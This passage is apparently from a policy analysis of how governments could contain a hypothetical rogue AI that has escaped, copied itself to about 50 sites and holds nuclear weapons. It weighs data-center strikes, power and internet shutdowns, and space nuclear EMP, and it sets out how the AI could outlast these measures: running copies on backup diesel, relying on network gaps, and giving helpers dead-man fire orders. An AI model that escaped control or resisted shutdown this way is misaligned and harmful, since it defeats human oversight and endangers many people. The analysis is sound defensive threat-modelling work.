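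In an editorial, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the report "highly inflammatory" and described talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism". It said some of these ideas might later become official policy, since people move between CNAS and the government. It also warned that if one country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, no country's would be safe. The editorial gives some idea of how China might react to an American claim that a strike on a Chinese data center was necessary, though it is not an official reply.

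Academic critics have mostly attacked the race that would make strikes tempting. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among several risks that could each kill at least 100 million people. If governments believe that the first country with AGI will be able to dominate the rest, they have a reason to attack before a rival builds it. The two philosophers doubt that the winner would gain that much control. They also reject the assumption that a race is inevitable, because what one country does affects whether its rivals race. They favor cooperation but leave room for "carefully crafted" deterrence, so they don't oppose every form of the idea behind MAIM.

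### Applying these plans to a rogue AI

MAIM is a plan for preventing a dangerous AI, and it depends on the project still being under way. An unfinished model may exist at only a few sites, and training it may depend on one very large data center, so wrecking that center could delay the project by months or more. In the six-weapon case, developers finished the model long ago and copies have spread to 50 sites. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that once a powerful AI is loose, people may never regain control.

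The threat would also no longer be mutual. Under MAIM, each state holds back partly because it could lose its own data centers and AI projects. A rogue AI would be using other people's data centers and would have no national AI industry to protect. It might value the computing power enough to bargain over it, but it could also respond to a strike with a nuclear weapon.

Other countries might help a government shut down a rogue AI on their territory. China would never turn off its own most important AI project because the United States asked it to, and would defend the site against attack. But it would have much less reason to protect a rogue AI that was stealing its electricity, unless it feared that the AI would launch a nuclear attack on it next. The gentlest methods, such as asking the host country to turn the AI off, might therefore be the most useful, though they hardly feature in the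 debate over rival states.

Some of the preparation would help in either case. A government that had tracked its rivals' chips would have a head start in looking for the AI, at least at large sites. Building data centers away from cities would reduce the potential deaths from a strike. Deciding in advance what would trigger a strike, and how to announce it, would also help, but the government would have to inform the country hosting the AI as well as the AI itself.

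But planning to attack a rival's data centers could make it harder to deal with a rogue AI inside one. An American strike on a Chinese site would look the same on Chinese radar whether the target was a rogue AI or China's best research project. If American officials had spent years discussing strikes to keep China from winning an AI race, China's leaders would have good reason to suspect that the rogue AI was an excuse.

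Countries that expect attacks will also build data centers differently. Since the Iranian strikes, the UAE has been considering whether to spread its five-gigawatt campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that Emirati officials have also hinted at putting data centers underground. Both measures would make sense for a government worried about drones, but they would also protect any rogue AI that got into the data centers.

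## Cutting off electricity and networks

Even a data center buried under a desert would need electricity and a network connection, and a government could try to cut off either one without bombing the site. An outage wouldn't destroy the AI, which could restart from its drives when the power came back. The value of the outage would depend on how long it lasted and what people managed to do in that time.

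### How long a data center runs without the grid

Data center operators plan for occasional grid failures. Batteries carry the load for the minute or so that diesel generators need to start, and the site then runs on diesel until the fuel is gone. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, which draws on research by the Better Data Center Project, a policy group, reports that a grid disturbance lasting seconds can leave a data center on its generators for hours. One Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. By the end of 2025, data centers in Virginia had permits for more than 10,500 generators, totaling 27 gigawatts.

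A large data center running at full power would probably last two to four days on its backup fuel. Latitude Media gives a maximum of 96 hours. Kelly, in *The Diesel Dilemma Series*, calls 48 hours typical, but he works for Enchanted Rock, which sells a competing kind of backup power and benefits if diesel looks inadequate. Nathalie Limandibhratha, a power analyst at BloombergNEF, says in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers' Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* that there is no consensus on how much backup a data center needs, and that some business leaders in Texas are considering 50 to 100 hours.

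Fuel deliveries could keep the generators running longer, though not easily at the largest sites. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calls it nearly impossible to refuel a 500-megawatt data center during an outage, and a rough calculation supports this. Diesel generators burn about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the site would need about 840,000 gallons a day, or more than 90 tanker trucks. A government could stop those trucks at the gate. Fuel can also become scarce without an embargo. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reported in April that war in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40 percent in the United States and up to 80 percent elsewhere.

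An AI could make the fuel last much longer by using less electricity. If each of the 93 generators at the Manassas site had its own 48-hour tank, running them all at once would empty the tanks in two days, but running them one at a time would take 186 days. A single 2.5-megawatt generator could power about 125 copies at 20 kilowatts each. The real numbers would be lower, since cooling also takes electricity and the wiring might not let every generator feed the same machines. The AI would also need control of the building's electrical switches or help from someone inside, but it might then keep some copies running for months.

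A small site would need even less fuel. The generator for one set of 16 chips would burn about 40 gallons a day, which one person could deliver in a pickup truck.

Some data centers will not depend on the grid, so disconnecting them from it would not shut them down unless someone also stopped the gas that fuels their own power plants. American developers tired of waiting for grid connections are planning gas-fired plants on site. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects these plants to supply around 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. The plants are expensive because a data center that relies on one needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, and the IEA finds that the grid is still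 the preferred option for most data centers.

### One site, one region or a whole grid

A utility can disconnect a single building from the outside, and corrupted software inside the building can't prevent it. The building's backup generators would then start, but officials who could get in to stop them could also unplug the AI's machines, so cutting grid power would add little. It would be more useful if the owner refused to cooperate and the police could not enter quickly, since it would at least limit how much of the building the AI could use. But it would also give the AI's other copies days of warning.

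Cutting power to a whole region could stop machines at sites that nobody had found. If investigators suspected that a copy of the AI was in a particular city, the government could shut off the city's electricity and stop every machine without its own supply. A rented office with 16 chips is hard to find and may have no generator, so a blackout could work better there than a search. But large data centers have backup generators and would be among the last places to lose power. Homes and most offices would lose it at once, many mobile phone masts would fail within hours as their batteries ran down, and investigators would have to work in the same blackout.

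Shutting down whole grids would be a very inefficient way to reach the AI. The IEA estimates that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7 percent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) cites a higher Energy Institute figure of 788 terawatt-hours, or about 2 percent of world demand. The two organizations apparently count differently, but on either figure, roughly 98 percent of the electricity cut off by a worldwide blackout would have gone to uses other than data centers. The IEA expects data centers' share to reach only about 3 percent by 2030.

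The AI itself would use a much smaller share of the world's electricity. If all 50 copies in the six-weapon case ran on 16 chips each, they would draw about one megawatt in total, out of a world average load of about 3.3 million megawatts. Even if the AI filled 50 data centers of 150 megawatts each, it would use about 0.2 percent.

The blackout would also have to last longer than the backup generators could run, which means at least four days and possibly months. An outage that long would kill people and cause financial losses.

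### Vermeer's analysis of an internet shutdown

Cutting off networks would leave the AI running but might stop it from doing much. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines this as one of three possible responses to an AI that has spread around the world. The others are electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations in space, which Vermeer doubts would be viable, and software built to fight the AI. He chose these three because they might have a worldwide effect and because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone and at short notice. He assumes the AI is likely to cause imminent catastrophe for humanity and the US government.

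Those criteria exclude much of what a government in the six-weapon case would try first. Vermeer leaves out cutting power to data centers and isolating parts of a network because both are local measures, and physical strikes on power and computing infrastructure because they would be hard to carry out globally. He also does not consider deterring, coercing or persuading the AI. He thinks the local and nontechnical options are probably critical to an overall strategy, and he does not object to the others. He suggests that officials who can identify specific targets might cut power to a group of data centers or a region instead of using a pulse.

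Vermeer lists what would have to be true for each option to work and considers how plausible that is. He did no experiments or simulations, and he calls the analysis preliminary. He argues that the internet, which he considers in three layers, has few if any central points of failure.

Networks exchange routing information to determine where to send traffic. The largest networks belong to many companies, most of them probably outside the United States, and shutting down routing worldwide would require nearly all of those companies to act at once. Even then, a capable AI might set up other routes through machines it controlled.

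The naming system turns the names people type, such as a website's address, into the numbers computers use. Control is more concentrated here, with twelve organizations running the servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If those servers were shut down, most names would keep working for about a day, because many other machines keep copies of the records. The loss might barely affect the AI, because it could use the numbers directly.

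The internet's physical layer consists of cables, satellites and the buildings where networks connect. There are more than 1,000 of these buildings and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and large companies have also built private links. Vermeer judges that nobody could disconnect all of this quickly enough to matter.

Even a successful shutdown would, in his words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would have to remove it some other way and organize that across many countries without the internet.

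Containment could still help a great deal by stopping the AI from copying itself to replace its losses between waves of attacks. If each wave had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 known sites, the chance that a copy survived at any of them would fall from 92 percent after the first wave to 12 percent after the second and under 1 percent after the third. A copy that the government didn't know about would survive all three.

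A partial shutdown would delay copying the AI's weights far more than sending orders, because the weights contain far more data. The table compares a terabyte of weights with an order of 1,000 characters. The slowest connection in the table is about as fast as a basic satellite phone.

| Connection speed | Time to copy the weights | Time to send the order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Under a second |
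| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Under a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Under a second |
| 2.4 kilobits per second | 106 years | About 3 seconds |

A government that cut off 99.9 percent of the AI's connections could keep it from spreading much, but the AI could still send an order to fire through any link the government had missed.

### Software to fight the AI

Vermeer's third option is to attack the AI's copies with software. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another would look for copies and delete them. He thinks this approach has a better chance than the other two but is highly speculative. Software independent enough to beat the AI might also escape human control, and restrictions meant to prevent that might make it too weak to win. The software would have an advantage because governments could give it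 whole data centers to run on, while the AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer suggests using the software before shutting down the internet, because it can't reach copies on disconnected machines.

He concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore especially important. He considered only options that one country could carry out alone, so the first conclusion is limited to those. If countries made agreements beforehand, he writes, they could respond together with local, regional and national measures, which would probably do less damage than a single worldwide one. In the six-weapon case, that would mean arranging shutdowns with possible host countries before any of them hosted a copy of the AI.

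### Iran's internet shutdowns in 2026

No government has tried to shut down the whole world's internet, but several have shut down their own country's. Iran did it twice in early 2026. On January 8, during mass protests, the country's internet traffic fell by nearly 90 percent in half an hour and reached effectively zero less than two hours later, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*.

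At first the Iranian authorities cut off almost everything. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the cut included the country's domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that normally give privileged users wider access. About 3 percent of the Iranian networks that researchers tested from abroad still responded, which could be a measurement error or connections the government had kept for approved users. *Who Had Access to the Internet During the Shutdown?* (Factnameh) found that some state-linked news agencies and channels connected to the Revolutionary Guards kept posting.

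Limited service returned in late January. The government cut the country off again on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked. One monitoring group put connectivity at about 4 percent of normal, and another put it at about 1 percent a day later, according to Aceto and colleagues. This shutdown lasted until late May, according to *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (Associated Press, 2026). Iranians could still use the domestic network, though they complained of poor service and heavy censorship. Senior officials had SIM cards that reached the global internet, and the government later gave the same access to some professions.

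Iran was unusually well prepared for a shutdown. Its international traffic passes through two main gateways, and the government controls all the major telecom companies in some way. The government had also carried out three nationwide disruptions since 2019. Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) describes the separate domestic internet Iran has developed. A government would find it much harder to do the same in two hours if its country's networks belonged to hundreds of independent companies.

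The Iranian government wanted to stop some 90 million people from communicating freely, and it could do that despite a few gaps in the shutdown. A rogue AI would need only one gap, which it might find by stealing an official's login or taking over a machine that the government had kept online. Copies of the AI within the same country could also communicate over a domestic network. Iran left some connections open for its own use even during a war, when it had strong reasons to close them all, and other governments would probably do the same for their armed forces and hospitals. The measurements show how little ordinary traffic got through, but they are weak evidence of whether a skilled intruder could have used the remaining connections.

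### Firing without a connection

Isolating the AI could stop it from sending new orders. That would help most if the AI were sending forged orders from far away to a state's own crews. It would not help against a copy running beside the weapons, or if the people or machines holding the weapons already had their instructions.

Human commanders make this kind of arrangement too. On March 1, 2026, after attacks on Gulf countries that had acted as intermediaries for Iran, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that Iranian military units had become "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) and Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026) report the interview.

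Araghchi had an obvious reason to say this, since it suggested that nobody in Tehran had decided to attack Oman. *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, from the think tank Middle East Forum, disputes a similar claim by Iran's president, arguing that firing 137 missiles and 209 drones toward the UAE on the first day took more coordination than disorganized units could manage. But units following a plan they received beforehand could also launch a large opening attack. The episode doesn't prove that isolated Iranian units fired on their own, but it shows why cutting communications might not stop an attack that was already planned.

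An AI that expected to lose its connections could tell its helpers to fire if they heard nothing from it for a certain time, so that isolating it would set off an attack. This would also be risky for the AI, because an ordinary network failure could use up weapons it wanted to keep for bargaining. It would therefore have a reason to allow some delay, which the government could use to look for the weapons. But the government would probably not know whether such an instruction existed or how long the delay was.

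Isolation would also keep the AI from calling off an attack. If its helpers were due to fire on Friday unless they heard otherwise, cutting the AI off on Thursday would leave it unable to stop them. A government that wanted the AI to accept terms and stand its weapons down would have to leave it at least one connection. Officials could read every message before passing it on, but they might not recognize an order to fire if the AI and its helpers had agreed on the wording beforehand.

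## Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations in space

A government needs help from utilities, telecom companies and other governments to cut off electricity and networks wherever a copy of the AI is running. It could detonate a nuclear weapon in space without anyone's help. The explosion would produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. Vermeer considers the option mainly because the pulse covers so much area. Like a regional blackout, it could also stop machines that nobody has found.

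### A fast pulse and a slow one

The fast part of the pulse, called E1, lasts less than a millionth of a second and creates voltages in anything that conducts electricity. Long wires collect more of its energy than short ones, so equipment attached to long cables is in the most danger. A surge may only force a device to restart, or it may destroy components.

The slow part, E3, can last for several minutes and threatens long power lines. The explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through the lines and into the large transformers that connect lines of different voltages. The currents can overheat a transformer, or make many draw so much extra power that voltage collapses across a whole region. Solar storms have a similar effect, and one blacked out Quebec for nine hours in 1989, according to Physics Today's *Senate panel explores the EMP threat*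 (2017).

Between the two comes a part that resembles the effect of nearby lightning, and the power industry's studies expect little damage from it.

### Starfish Prime

Much of the public evidence comes from a single test, Starfish Prime, in which the United States detonated a thermonuclear warhead in space about 900 miles from Hawaii on July 9, 1962. Boatman (2022), in *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*, reports that some streetlights in Hawaii went out and that Kauai lost communications with the other islands. The pulse was far larger than physicists had expected.

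The damage on the ground was still small. Rabinowitz estimates in *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid* that 1 to 3 percent of Oahu's more than 10,000 streetlights failed. Fuses had cut off some strings of lights, which crews easily restored. The power company reported no broken lines. Rabinowitz, who worked for the power industry's research institute, also writes that Hawaii's telephones, radio and television kept working, which conflicts with the report about Kauai. He doubts that the pulse caused even the streetlight failures, but a Sandia National Laboratories analysis, *Did high-altitude EMP (electromagnetic pulse) cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*, concludes that it did. Sandia calculated that the direction a circuit ran helped determine whether its fuses blew.

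Satellites fared much worse. Electrons from the Starfish Prime explosion became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and, by Boatman's count, damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The Stimson Center lists a British and a Soviet satellite among those damaged, along with Telstar, an American communications satellite. Telstar was launched the day after the test, so the pulse itself cannot have harmed it.

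Starfish Prime is a poor guide to what would happen now, because Hawaii in 1962 had almost no digital electronics and no power lines of continental length. The United States and the Soviet Union ran more high-altitude nuclear tests later that year, but in 1963 they agreed to stop testing above ground. The scientist who led the magnetic measurements of Starfish Prime kept the tapes in his garage for four decades. In 2022, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented a detailed simulation of the slow pulse, which they had checked against his data.

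### How many detonations it would take

A single detonation could affect more than a million square kilometers, but Vermeer estimates that most of that area would get less than half the pulse's maximum strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometers would get more than three-quarters of it. The contiguous United States has an area of about 8 million square kilometers, so simple division suggests that covering it at that higher strength would take about 80 detonations. Vermeer's own estimate is roughly 50 to 100.

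Vermeer uses the same method for the world. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, and covering a tenth of it with a high-strength pulse would take about 150 detonations. These figures are rough because he read the affected area off a diagram in a 2010 study. Fewer detonations would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough.

Covering a tenth of the world's land would leave plenty of room for hidden copies of the AI. By the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take 1,500 detonations, nearly as many as the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, though how much is unknown. A copy in a region not yet hit might learn of the first detonation and have time to prepare.

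The main reason to use a pulse would be to reach data centers at unknown sites, which is also why it would require so many weapons. A government could use far fewer if it aimed only at known data centers, but it would then have the gentler options already described.

### Sheltered machines and exposed power lines

Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a viable weapon against a rogue AI only if the electronics failed, the government had enough suitable weapons, the pulse harmed the AI more than it harmed humanity, and other nuclear states did not launch a massive counterattack.

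Nobody can confirm, without setting off a real pulse, that the electronics would fail. Buildings provide some protection. Windowless metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and concrete or masonry also weakens it, though less. Many large data centers are windowless buildings of this kind. Modern electronics often have protection against static electricity, which would also help, though how much is hard to predict.

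The pulse might therefore work better against an office with 16 chips and a row of windows than against a large data center. It would probably work worst against a copy stored on an unplugged drive, which has no cables to collect the energy. Even if the pulse had a 90 percent chance of disabling each of the 50 sites, an average of five would still be working.

The grid is much less sheltered because its lines run outdoors for hundreds of kilometers and collect energy from both the fast and the slow pulse. Many of the AI's machines would therefore probably survive while the electricity supply around them failed. The data centers would then switch to backup generators. The Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Urged to Rapidly Prepare for Electromagnetic Pulse Attack* reports that a commission advising Congress warned that a pulse could damage emergency equipment, so the generators might fail as well.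 But an AI that needed only a few generators could keep running without the rest.

### The dispute over grid damage

The EMP Commission holds the gravest view of what would happen to the grid. Its *Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2017) warns that a country with only a few nuclear weapons could use a pulse to threaten the United States' survival as a viable country. The report expected even the smallest such attack to leave parts of the country without electricity for a year or longer, according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns 'blackout' of electricity, food, water*.

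The main evidence against this is a three-year study by the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit whose members generate and deliver about 90 percent of US electricity. EPRI (2019) concluded that a pulse could black out a region but would not bring down the national grid. It expected little damage to large transformers, which matters because losing many of them at once could make a blackout last a long time.

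EPRI's researchers modeled the surges that the fast pulse would cause in equipment, then tested in the laboratory how much the equipment could withstand. They concentrated on relays, which detect faults on power lines. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, a moderate pulse would disrupt or damage about 5 percent of the digital relays at the ends of transmission lines, and a severe pulse about 15 percent.

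Simulations of the slow pulse covered a detonation over each of 11 American locations. Horton (2019), in *Perspectives on Protecting the Electric Grid from an Electromagnetic Pulse*, told the Senate that hundreds or thousands of transformers might carry worrying currents, but that only 3 to 14 risked damage from overheating. The slow pulse ends too soon to heat the others enough to damage them. In 1993, Oak Ridge National Laboratory had expected no significant transformer damage, while in 2010 the consulting firm Metatech thought a pulse could damage up to 100 transformers.

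William Graham, the EMP Commission's chairman, wrote in 2017 that an earlier EPRI report "grossly underestimates" the threat, according to Physics Today. Military, government, academic and industry specialists reviewed the 2019 study and published their objections in *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019).

EPRI has an interest in the answer, since more than 60 utilities helped fund the study and utilities would have to install any protection that regulators required. Its published tests and simulations are still better evidence about transmission lines than the commission's general warnings, but the study left out power plants, local distribution lines and customers' equipment. EPRI's forecast of a normal recovery also assumes that utilities have already protected their equipment against the fast pulse. If they haven't, engineers might have to restart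 the grid with damaged controls and communications.

Later research has not settled the matter. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has led a project on power plants, a gap in EPRI's study. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) describes a simulation tool that Sandia, Los Alamos and other institutions are building because the extent of the American grid's vulnerability "is not well known". The advocacy group Secure the Grid warned in *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (November 2025) that the slow pulse could do catastrophic damage through unprotected transformers.

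Each of EPRI's simulations involved a single detonation, as do many of the graver warnings. A campaign of 50 to 100 detonations would go far beyond anything EPRI tested, so EPRI's reassuring results would not apply.

The dispute has limited bearing on the choice of target. If the grid recovered as quickly as EPRI expects, power could return before the AI ran out of generator fuel. If the commission is right, the blackout would outlast most generators, but it would also do enormous harm to people, and the AI would need only about a megawatt to keep all 50 copies running.

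A long blackout would also weaken the human response, because people would need power, networks and computers to fight what was left of the AI. Vermeer warns that the AI might recover from backups or use shielded robots. The Space Review calls any deliberate nuclear blast in low orbit "a disaster for the entire world". The government itself would lose satellites, including some it was using to look for the five reserve weapons.

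### What other nuclear states would see

Other governments would see nuclear weapons detonate overhead and have to guess why. According to the EMP Commission, the United States worried during the Cold War that the Soviet Union would use an electromagnetic pulse to disable American leaders and their ability to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state that detected a pulse now would have good reason to expect missiles to follow soon. Vermeer writes that the strike would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear attack unless the striker had credibly explained itself beforehand, and that even partner countries might respond in kind.

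The striker also could not confine the effects to one country. The pulse would cover a million square kilometers, about the area of Egypt, so one aimed at a data center in a small state would reach several of its neighbors. Some of those neighbors might have nuclear weapons or be allied with a country that does.

Washington could warn Beijing first, if the new incident channel was working. Chinese leaders would then have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to let their main rival set off nuclear weapons above or near their territory. If they believed the AI was in Chinese data centers, they would surely prefer to cut the power themselves. Otherwise, they would take the warning as notice of an attack. Either way, the AI might learn of the plan from the warning.

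### The reserve weapons after a pulse

A pulse would be especially unreliable against nuclear weapons that the AI had already deployed. Graham and Pry (2017), in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack*, write that the Defense Department made major efforts during the Cold War to ensure that American strategic forces could operate after an electromagnetic attack. Nobody thought it necessary to do the same for civilian infrastructure. If the AI had taken its weapons from an arsenal built to withstand a pulse, they might well still work after a pulse that disabled the hospitals and power stations around them.

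If a distant copy of the AI controlled the weapons through ordinary equipment, the pulse could destroy that equipment, which might stop the AI from sending new orders. It might also disable an unprotected truck or launcher. But, as with cutting the AI's connections, accomplices might have instructions to fire if they stopped hearing from the AI. If they did fire, the damage to communications might leave the government unable to warn the people in danger.

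Vermeer would use a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) only against an AI that threatens humanity's existence, and only after everything else has failed. An AI with five weapons is very dangerous, but if it has fired one far from any town and is waiting for an answer, it has not yet reached that point. To cover even one large country with the pulse, the government would have to detonate at least ten times as many nuclear weapons as the AI has left.

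## Damage to the retaliating country itself

Unlike a country that bombs an enemy's power stations, a government attacking a rogue AI would mostly be attacking infrastructure that its own people use. It could therefore do itself serious harm even if nobody fired back. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation is the extreme case, but even switching off a regional grid could kill people and hamper the officials looking for the AI's weapons.

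### What people lose along with the AI

Waterworks need electricity to treat and pump water. Hospitals usually have generators, but patients on ventilators or oxygen machines at home may have only a few hours of battery power, or none. Shops need electricity to keep food cold, and usually a network connection to take card payments. Filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, including fuel for ambulances and generators.

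Some of these dependencies are circular. Many power stations burn gas from wells and processing plants that run on electricity, so a blackout can reduce the fuel available for restoring power. FERC (2021), the American energy regulator, attributed 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production during a severe freeze in February 2021 to power losses at gas facilities.

The government's own response has the same weakness. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* points out that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks rely on the same commercial power and servers as industry. A government could keep a few command centers running through almost any damage. But to fight the AI, it would also need utility crews, cloud engineers and telecom staff, most of whom work in ordinary buildings and use ordinary phones.

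### Texas in February 2021

The freeze hit Texas hardest. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half the state's record winter demand. The grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Temperatures stayed below freezing for more than six days, and some people had no power for four of them.

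FERC and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, estimate that more than 4.5 million people lost power in the 2021 Texas winter storm, but that is probably far too low. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) gives a similar figure, 4.3 million, for customers, and one customer can be a whole household. The Hobby School of Public Affairs' *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas* reports on a survey of 1,500 residents, 69 percent of whom said they had lost power that week, for an average of 42 hours. If the respondents were typical, about 18 million Texans lost power at some point.

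The same survey gives some idea of how one failure led to others. Almost half of the respondents lost running water, for an average of 52 hours, longer than the power cuts. Internet service failed for 71 percent, and three-quarters had trouble getting food, though icy roads must have been partly to blame. Of those who stayed in homes without power, 8 percent used a grill or smoker indoors for heat, which can cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

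Texas's final count of deaths from the storm was 246. According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 people died from the cold, 19 from carbon monoxide, and 25 from existing illnesses that got worse, for instance because their dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped. The state health department's report, Texas DSHS (2021), included a death only if a medical certifier had verified its connection to the storm, so the count would leave out a heart attack that nobody linked to a cold house.

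BuzzFeed News (2021) avoided that problem by comparing deaths from all causes except COVID-19 with the number expected from earlier years. This method is better at finding deaths that doctors did not connect with the storm. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending February 20, with a range of 426 to 978. Academic researchers reviewed the analysis.

Neither number separates the effect of the blackout from that of the cold, which would have killed some people even if the power had stayed on. Comparing nursing homes provides a partial check, because they all went through the same storm. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 Texas homes lost power or water, and that their residents had a slightly higher death rate afterwards than residents of other homes.

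### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

The largest recent European blackout happened in mild weather and without an attack. At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost virtually all their electricity after a cascade of failures that took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* puts the number of people affected at around 60 million. The expert panel's final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to several technical problems, mainly in how the system controlled voltage.

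Digital Substation gives restoration times of 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, but many customers got their power back sooner and some waited longer. About 55 percent of Spain's supply had returned by 22:55 that evening, and 99 percent by 7:00 the next morning.

Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout, with a range of 28 to 300. Most were women aged 85 and over. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* uses a different model and estimates 20 fewer deaths than expected on the day of the blackout, then 84 excess deaths the next day and 83 the day after. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal,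 or in Spain over the whole week. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

Emergency services struggled during the blackout in Spain. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackout in Spain* that no ambulance service in the country had a plan for a blackout. Mobile networks became overloaded or failed, and in some areas people could not reach the emergency number. Some services still had older radios that would have worked, but the staff often didn't know how to use them. In the one region with published figures, emergency calls fell slightly, possibly because people couldn't get through. A government that cut off its own country's power could therefore see few reports of harm at first and conclude that things were going well.

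### Amazon's Virginia outage in October 2025

A society can also lose many digital services while the power stays on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure at its data centers in northern Virginia in October 2025. Two automatic programs that maintain internet address records interfered with each other and emptied the record for DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Software could no longer find the database, and engineers had to correct the record by hand.

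They restored it in just over two and a half hours, but by then other systems had failed too. Most services recovered by 2:20 p.m. on October 20, after 14 and a half hours, but some customers' databases took until the next morning. Customers had trouble starting new servers, running programs and signing in. People phoning companies that used Amazon's call center service heard busy tones or silence. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute reports disruption to banking, logistics and government operations.

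Servers already running when the failure began mostly kept working. A copy of a rogue AI on one of them might have continued to run while the people hunting it struggled to start new machines. The AI would also have had trouble renting more servers there, so the failure would have slowed its spread.

The outage also disabled some of the tools for fixing it. AWS customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. Akamai, which sells competing cloud services, says that customers' written instructions for manually switching to backups relied on AWS systems that had gone down. AWS engineers had no established recovery procedure for one of the failed systems and tried several fixes before one worked.

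### A longer outage, on purpose

In all three cases, engineers restored service as quickly as they could. A government using a blackout against an AI would have to keep the power off until the data centers' generators ran out of fuel, which would take at least two to four days. The shortest useful blackout would therefore last about as long as the worst ones in Texas.

Two past blackouts give a rough estimate of the deaths from a longer one. If 18 million Texans lost power for an average of 42 hours, that is about 32 million person-days without power, and 702 excess deaths is about 22 per million person-days. In mainland Spain, about 45 million people lost power for around 10 hours, or 19 million person-days, and the rate was about 9 deaths per million person-days. At those rates, a two-week blackout affecting 50 million people would kill roughly 6,000 to 15,000.

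The true number could be well outside that range, because the Texas rate includes deaths from the cold itself and both estimates of excess deaths are very uncertain. Deaths per day would probably rise as the outage went on, as hospitals ran short of generator fuel, shops ran out of food, and failing sewage and water systems potentially spread disease. Texas could also get help from 49 other states, whereas a country that shut down its whole grid would need help from abroad.

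A planned blackout has some advantages over an accidental one. The government could wait for mild weather, leave hospitals and waterworks connected, move patients who depend on machines, and tell people to store water. It could also rotate the cuts so that no district went without power for more than a few hours. But most ways to make a blackout easier on people would also help the AI. Rotation would let the AI's sites stop their generators and save fuel, and a public warning would give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere.

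### Comparing the two losses

A government could compare how much capability each side would lose, and for how long. For the AI, capability means the work it can do, such as breaking into systems, running human helpers and making copies. For people, it means their ability to search for the AI and its weapons, coordinate with other countries and keep the public alive. If the AI loses a share a of its capability for s days, and the people fighting it lose a share h of theirs for t days, the option favors the people only if

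a × s > h × t

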